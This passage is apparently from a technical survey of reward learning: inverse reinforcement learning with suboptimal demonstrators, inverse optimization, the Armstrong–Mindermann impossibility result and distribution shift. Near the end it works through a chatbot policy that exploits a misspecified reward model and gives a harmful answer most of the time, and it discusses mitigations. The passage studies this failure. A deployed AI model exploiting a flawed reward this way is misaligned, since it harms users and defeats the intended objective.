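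More demonstrators can help if the observer knows how good they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) starts with one optimal expert and adds others whose shortfalls are known. Each added expert gives linear constraints on the reward. If one operator repairs optimally and another, who never repairs, falls exactly 0.5 short of optimal, the observer learns that (r₂ + r₃)/2 − r₁ = 0.5. From the optimal expert alone, the observer would learn only that this difference is not negative.

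Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit εₖ on her suboptimality, and the feasible set contains the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds her limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and if the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward. They prove that the set approaches the one for an optimal demonstrator if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. This also holds when every demonstrator is poor, provided that any reward under which the truly optimal policy is far from optimal would also make at least one demonstrator exceed her limit.

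They tested both situations on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, using 100 recordings per demonstrator. In the first test, the k-th demonstrator knew k shortcuts, so later demonstrators were better. In the second, each demonstrator knew one shortcut, and no two knew the same one. The table gives the gap of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
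|---|---|---|---|
| Growing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to the best policy. The maximum-entropy method fits the pooled behaviour, most of which ignores any given shortcut. But the score measures a gap under the learned reward rather than true regret. A reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect zero and be useless for choosing a policy. The selection rule works against such rewards by maximizing the difference between the demonstrators and a poor baseline, so flat rewards probably don't explain the results, though measuring true regret would have settled the question.

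A second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. The learned model ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score. The method's weak point is still the limits εₖ. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but this requires some other way to measure performance.

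### From learned models to learned rewards

In decision-focused reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, the reward is known and the dynamics are not. The learner picks the model of the dynamics whose best policy earns the most reward in the real environment, even if the model predicts the next state poorly. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a step moves the agent by 1.5 along the first coordinate or 5 along the second. The model can represent only one step size, and ordinary fitting picks the average, 3.25. If the reward depends only on the first coordinate, decision-focused fitting picks a value near 1.5 and ignores the second coordinate without losing reward.

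The argument for judging a learned dynamics model by the decisions it leads to relies on a trusted reward that scores the outcomes. Applying the same argument to a learned reward also requires that we know which decisions were available, that demonstrators chose nearly as well as they could, and that later decisions are much like the observed ones. Inverse optimization has a substitute for each of these conditions, but each substitute has limits.

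### Scoring without a trusted reward

In reward learning, we lack a trusted reward, so inverse optimization uses the suboptimality gap under the learned reward as its loss. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, distinguish this loss from the SPO loss, which is measured under the true reward and which we usually cannot compute. A small suboptimality gap does not guarantee a small SPO loss.

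When a trusted objective does exist, inverse optimization can use it. Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, know the cost of every step and have a rough model of the dynamics. Their method has three steps:

1. Compare each recorded transition with the model's prediction to find the disturbance, for example a gust of wind.
2. Work out what the best action would have been, given the disturbances that actually followed.
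3. Fit a function Q(state, action) by minimizing the suboptimality gap, so that its lowest-cost action reproduces these improved actions using only past information.

The gap is convex here because Q is linear in its parameters. The improved actions are optimal only if the planning horizon is long enough and the disturbances do not depend on the controller's actions.

On a simulated quadrotor, the controller fitted to 3,000 recorded steps performed as well as conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, did with about ten times as much data. But the fitted controller also had a linear model of the quadrotor, which conservative Q-learning did not. On two standard walking and hopping robots, the researchers skipped the improvement step and only imitated the recorded actions. The table compares the final scores with those of the best of five established offline methods, and higher scores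 are better.

| Robot and records | Recorded behaviour | Inverse optimization | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 5,000 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, 1 million | 44.3 | 51.7 | 84.7 |
| Walker, 10,000 | 65.9 | 42.2 | 54.4 |
| Walker, 1 million | 62.1 | 71.8 | 85.4 |

With the full data, the method outscored the behaviour it imitated but scored well below methods that also used the recorded rewards. Its advantage is that it is smaller, with 9,390 parameters for the walker compared with 216,000 to 1.3 million for other methods. It learns Q, which combines immediate costs with later ones under the current dynamics, rather than a reward. The same kind of quantity misled the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example.

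A model trained for one reward may perform poorly under another, even when the training reward is trusted. When Sharma and colleagues changed the reward after training, the decision-focused models performed much worse. In a cancer-treatment simulator, models that performed equally well under the training reward differed widely under others. They propose training for the average result over a range of plausible rewards. In reward learning, the corresponding weakness would be a learned reward that works only under the dynamics in which the observer fitted it.

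### Dynamics as unknown constraints

In a Markov decision process, the feasible set depends on the dynamics, which the observer may not know, whereas the traveller's list of roads is easy to write down. Suppose r₃ = 3 and the operator's repairs succeed only 40% of the time. Repairing the machine until it works then gives an average reward of 3 × 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.86 per step, so she is right to run the worn machine for an average of 1. An observer who knows that r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0 but believes that repairs always succeed will conclude that r₃ is at most 2. If a reliable repair service later becomes available, a system that uses a learned reward with r₃ below 2 will advise her against using it. If she follows that advice, she will lose an average of 0.5 per step.

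Recordings show the results only of actions that the demonstrator tried. If an operator never makes repairs, her recordings can't be used to estimate how often repairs succeed, and neither can the tolerances of Kim, Zhang and colleagues. Even the true success rate may be the wrong number to use, because her choice depends on what she believes the rate to be, just as the drivers' routes depended on the travel times they expected.

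We could treat the dynamics as unknown constraints and learn them together with the reward, but the Bellman inequalities would then multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, so the fit would no longer be a linear program. Ren and colleagues extend the suboptimality gap and the decision distance to unknown constraints by also penalizing infeasibility. Their training problems are generally nonconvex even though they assume the objective is known. In one of their examples, two generators must meet a fixed demand, and all production switches from one to the other when their costs cross. A learner who leaves out the demand constraint and fits a quadratic cost cannot reproduce the switch, so learning constraints matters. But learning them together with the reward brings back the ambiguity, because an operator with r₃ = 3 and unreliable repairs behaves exactly like one with r₃ = 1.5 and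 perfect repairs.

### Demonstrators of unknown quality

Tolerances and declared limits allow for imperfect demonstrators, but someone has to choose them. In MACHINE, with r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, if an operator never repairs and loses at most ε, then r₃ ≤ 2 + 2ε. The true value of r₃ is 3, which satisfies this bound only if ε is at least 0.5. We cannot determine the right ε by observing her further.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The operator who never repairs may be maximizing a reward with a low r₃, may have a high r₃ but a habit of never repairing, or may be minimizing her reward. Watching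 her in more environments does not reveal which explanation is correct, because the planner can account for her behaviour there as well.

An agent that acts on the wrong reward can perform very poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and co-authors that, if any reward is possible, every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward. This is easy to show when the possible rewards include the negative of each one. Under a reward R, a policy's regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Under −R, its regret is its return under R minus the worst possible return under R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of them is half that difference or more.

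Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour cannot distinguish their preferences from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Changing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize it adds almost nothing to the length of any such program. Several absurd explanations are also about as short as any. One is a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Another is a planner that maximizes immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.

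Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify human biases in detail. This claim is a conjecture, and all the results about length depend on the programming language, which they assume is reasonable. The argument about opposite signs needs fewer assumptions and is more convincing. They conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that we cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

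Inverse optimization makes such an assumption when it specifies the forward problem. The forward problem excludes a person who minimizes her reward, and a limit ε excludes anyone who loses more than ε. The recovery theorems of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues do not contradict the impossibility result because they take such limits as given. If a limit is too low, the feasible set can exclude the true reward.

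### Decisions unlike those in the data

The guarantees for learned objectives apply if new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones, but a change in the dynamics can break them. In MACHINE, the rewards (1, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 2) lead to the same choice as long as repairs always succeed. Suppose the first reward is the true one and repairs on a new machine succeed only 10% of the time. Trying until a repair works then averages 3 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.27 per step, which is worse than running the worn machine for a reward of 1 per step. Under the second reward, repairing averages (1 + 2 × 0.1)/1.1 ≈ 1.09, so a learner with that reward keeps attempting repairs and loses about 0.73 of true reward per step.

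Training on a learned reward can cause this kind of shift even if the environment stays the same, because the new policy moves towards whatever the reward model rates highly. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers equally often. The true reward is 1 for 999 of them and 0 for the other, which is harmful. A reward model scores the 999 good answers correctly but gives the harmful one 10. Its mean squared error on the chatbot's answers is only 0.1.

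Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies each original probability by exp(learned reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With β = 1, the chatbot gives the harmful answer 89% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.999 to 0.11. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore weights prediction errors by how likely the optimized policy is to encounter them, and uses the weighted errors to bound regret. In the example, this weighting raises the squared error from 0.1 to 89.

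*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar weighting during training. As the policy changes, a reward model fitted to answers from the original policy becomes an inconsistent estimate for the new one. The method periodically retrains the reward model, weighting each old comparison according to how likely its answers are under the new policy. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but it requires the probabilities that the original policy assigned to its answers.

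Reweighting can only use answers that are in the data. A random sample of 500 answers from the chatbot has a 61% chance of missing the harmful one, in which case no choice of weights can correct its score. The online methods in the previous section can recover from such a mistake because the expert keeps choosing after the learner has made its recommendation. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to collect new human judgements on the answers that the updated policy gives.
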